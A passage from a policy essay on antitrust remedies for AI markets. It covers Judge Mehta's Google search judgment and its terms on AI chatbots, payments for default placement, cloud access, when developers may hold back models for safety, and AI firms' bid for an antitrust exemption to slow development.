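AI companies can benefit from the second list too. A competitor has to show that it plans to compete in or with the search markets, meet security standards and qualify again each year. The court named OpenAI as one company that should have no trouble doing so. Chatbots often look up current information before answering, and Mehta heard that building an index good enough for 80% of questions is manageable, but covering the more obscure 20% is much harder. The shared data should help most with those obscure questions, though the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that few users will switch because of better data alone.

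Google must also disclose important changes to its advertising auctions. The judgment lasts six years, and a technical committee helps to supervise it. Mehta rejected the more drastic proposals. He let Google keep Chrome because he was not convinced that its dominance came from the illegal contracts more than from good products, and he thought a sale would probably damage the browser. He also refused to order a later sale of Android, choice screens, a ban on favouring Google's own services, or new choices for publishers about how Google uses their content. Google does not have to share Gemini's training data, since there was little evidence that its search data had been used in the training.

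### Why the court included AI

Google objected that the case had never been about AI and that Gemini had no market power. It wanted to remain free to require phone makers to take Gemini if they wanted Google Maps or YouTube. It added that Microsoft could set such conditions for its own assistant, Copilot.

Mehta rejected these arguments in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Chatbots and search engines both answer questions, and Google was already combining them. Once a company has broken the law, American courts may forbid similar conduct in a closely related market, as they did with Microsoft two decades earlier. Mehta wrote that Google could not "replay its illegal conduct with its GenAI products". He found no evidence that Microsoft imposed such conditions, and said the aim was in any case to help Google's rivals compete, not to keep Google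 equal with them.

The AI terms cover products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. The government had wanted them to cover anything that used generative AI, which would have included features in Gmail and Google's photo service unrelated to search. The narrower definition keeps the judgment's early intervention focused on the danger it addresses.

Mehta also had evidence for the one-year limit. Google had proposed longer contracts that partners could leave each year without a penalty. But under the old contracts, partners had usually renewed without seriously considering an alternative. When a contract ends, both sides have to negotiate again, and competitors know when to make an offer.

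The remedy in the Google search case is the clearest example so far of a regulator or court restricting exclusive AI deals before any company dominated the market. The court could act this early only because Google had already lost the case over search. The government therefore did not have to prove that Gemini was dominant, and the court resolved remaining doubts about the remedy in the government's favour. The same rules do not bind Microsoft, Apple or OpenAI. If the search case had ended in 2021, the judgment would probably not have covered chatbots.

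### The payments Google may still make

Google paid partners more than $26 billion for search traffic in 2021. Mehta accepted that these payments discourage partners from changing anything and that a ban might revive competition. He refused to impose one mainly because phone makers and small browsers would lose money, which could raise phone prices and reduce innovation. Many partners would also keep Google as the default for free, leaving Google richer.

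AI also influenced this part of the decision. Investors had once avoided search companies, but AI developers were now receiving hundreds of billions of dollars. Mehta hoped these developers could compete with Google's offers, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover. He admitted he had to "gaze into a crystal ball", which is "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte", according to PBS's *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case*.

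His forecast depends on how much a start-up can bid and how much Google would pay to keep it out. Suppose a phone maker auctions the default place for an assistant each year. The place would earn Google $12 per phone and a start-up $5, because Google has a much better advertising business. Google wins by paying slightly more than $5. If the start-up has patient investors and values the new users at another $9, it can offer up to $14 and win. But a strong rival assistant might also cost Google $6 per phone in lost search profits, so Google would pay up to $18. Annual auctions therefore help only if the start-up has enough capital and the place is worth more to it than to Google, including the search profits Google would protect.

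The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, notes that many critics made this objection about outbidding and saw the remedies as a retreat from Mehta's strong ruling on liability. By September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, had also refused to break up Google, in the advertising technology case. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) makes a broader complaint. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. By contrast, Melamed (2025) largely approves of the search remedies, including the refusal to order a break-up, in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*.

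Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision to let Google pay Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that the decision leaves Google "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

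Google wants the court to throw out the whole ruling, arguing that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If Google wins, the AI terms should fall too, because they rest on the search violation. While the two sides wait for a hearing, they are still arguing about how to carry out the judgment. Google has told the trial court that the enforcers' proposals go beyond the court's order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

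### When rules on distribution should begin

Limits on exclusive deals should start now for companies that control an important phone system, browser, search engine or cloud service. These limits require no new engineering, and companies could sign the contracts again if the rule proved unnecessary. In the earlier break-even formula, suppose harmful tipping would cause a loss of 100, and a late remedy would cost 5 and recover a tenth of that loss. A limit that costs 1 and prevents a quarter of the loss is then worthwhile if the chance of harmful tipping is above about 4%, so it can be justified even if the market does not look close to tipping.

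A start-up without a platform should have more freedom. An exclusive deal with one phone maker might be its only way to reach a large audience, and the phone maker might pay for the model's development in return. A one-year limit modelled on the Google judgment would suit established platforms, with an exemption for developers below a certain size.

Payments for defaults are harder to judge. Banning them for everyone would also stop new developers from using them to compete with Google. A reasonable test would be to watch the first two rounds of annual contracts. If Google won almost every important default place for assistants despite serious offers from other companies, the case for stopping its payments would be much stronger. A ban would be unnecessary if Apple or Samsung regularly changed suppliers. Either result would be better evidence than the judge had in 2025, and the court could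 obtain the contracts.

Authorities should monitor cloud access earlier than its present state might suggest, because although they can end an exclusive contract in a day, they can't build a data centre. If developers lost access to computing power, there might be no spare capacity to give them by the time a remedy came two years later. Authorities should start collecting figures on waiting times, prices and reserved chips, and compare how cloud companies treat their partners and their partners' competitors. A temporary order would be justified if there were evidence that a powerful cloud company had refused to supply capacity in order to protect its own model or its partner's.

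A ban on spending commitments would go too far for now. Developers need huge sums, and an investor may offer less if it can't expect cloud business in return. Authorities could instead let a developer promise to spend a fixed amount on the investor's cloud, but challenge terms that stop it from using a second one.

A general duty to supply frontier models should wait longest. Suppose it prevented half the harm but cost 20, because developers would invest less if they had to sell their best models to competitors. With the other figures unchanged, the duty would be justified only if the chance of harmful tipping were above about 42%, which is hard to believe while leads last only a few months. It would make more sense to impose the duty once one company had stayed clearly ahead for 18 months or more and there was evidence that its customers could not use anything else. It is more urgent to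 act when a developer withdraws existing access. If a dominant developer sold its model to other businesses and then cut off those that competed with it, the case would resemble Meta's on WhatsApp, and the authority could order the developer to restore the old terms.

### When a developer holds a model back

Such an order would be dangerous if the developer had a good safety reason for limiting access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. They were to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before criminals had a comparable tool. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The safety concern therefore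 had a real basis, though some of the publicity exaggerated it.

Anthropic released a similar model to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker one. For about two months, the chosen organisations had an advantage over everybody else. The harm from that was probably small compared with the benefit of extra time to repair software. The next restriction could matter more if it lasted two years, or if the developer used its best model to build products that competed with those of the businesses it shut out.

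An authority can look for signs that a restriction is really about safety. The developer should publish its conditions for access and let outside experts test the danger. It should admit competitors that meet the same security standards as its favoured partners, and its own products should not offer the public abilities that it says are too dangerous for others to sell. A developer that fails these tests may still have a genuine concern, but it should have to explain why it failed. The authority should still consider supervised access for qualified companies before requiring a developer to release a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

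Keeping a model inside the company also has risks, and Anthropic itself said that doing so does not make the model safe. The staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubted that their strongest models were safe to release disagreed about whether to keep future ones for internal use. Competition authorities can't settle that disagreement, but they should not treat every unreleased model as a refusal to supply.

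### Asking for permission to slow down

A developer that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to its competitors unless they wait too. AI companies have therefore approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption from antitrust law that would let them agree to slow development. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", business slang for building protection against competitors.

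It is reasonable to suspect that leading AI companies would support a joint pause for commercial reasons, because it could protect them from competitors about to overtake them. Agreements between competitors to release less, or later, are also what antitrust law most clearly forbids. Chatbot subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. But the commercial benefit doesn't prove that the safety concern is false, since a real danger can give honest and cynical companies the same reason to ask for a pause.

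Officials have left some room for cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The EU antitrust chief's view that competition reduces risk is only partly reassuring. Competition gives customers alternatives to an unsafe product and avoids dependence on one company's judgement, but it also pushes developers to release models sooner.

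Accounts differ on how much the companies are asking for. Law360 describes a broad exemption, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had requested a narrow waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

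Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share information about security flaws, dangerous behaviour and testing methods. They can do this without discussing prices, customers or release dates, and regulators could publish the guidance now. An agreement to delay models or limit computing power is different because it directly restricts competition. If such a pause became necessary, a public authority should set its conditions and length, apply them to every developer above the same level of capability, and end it on a fixed date unless new evidence justified an extension. Smaller developers would also need an affordable way to take the required tests, or the pause could still leave the market to the companies that had asked for it.
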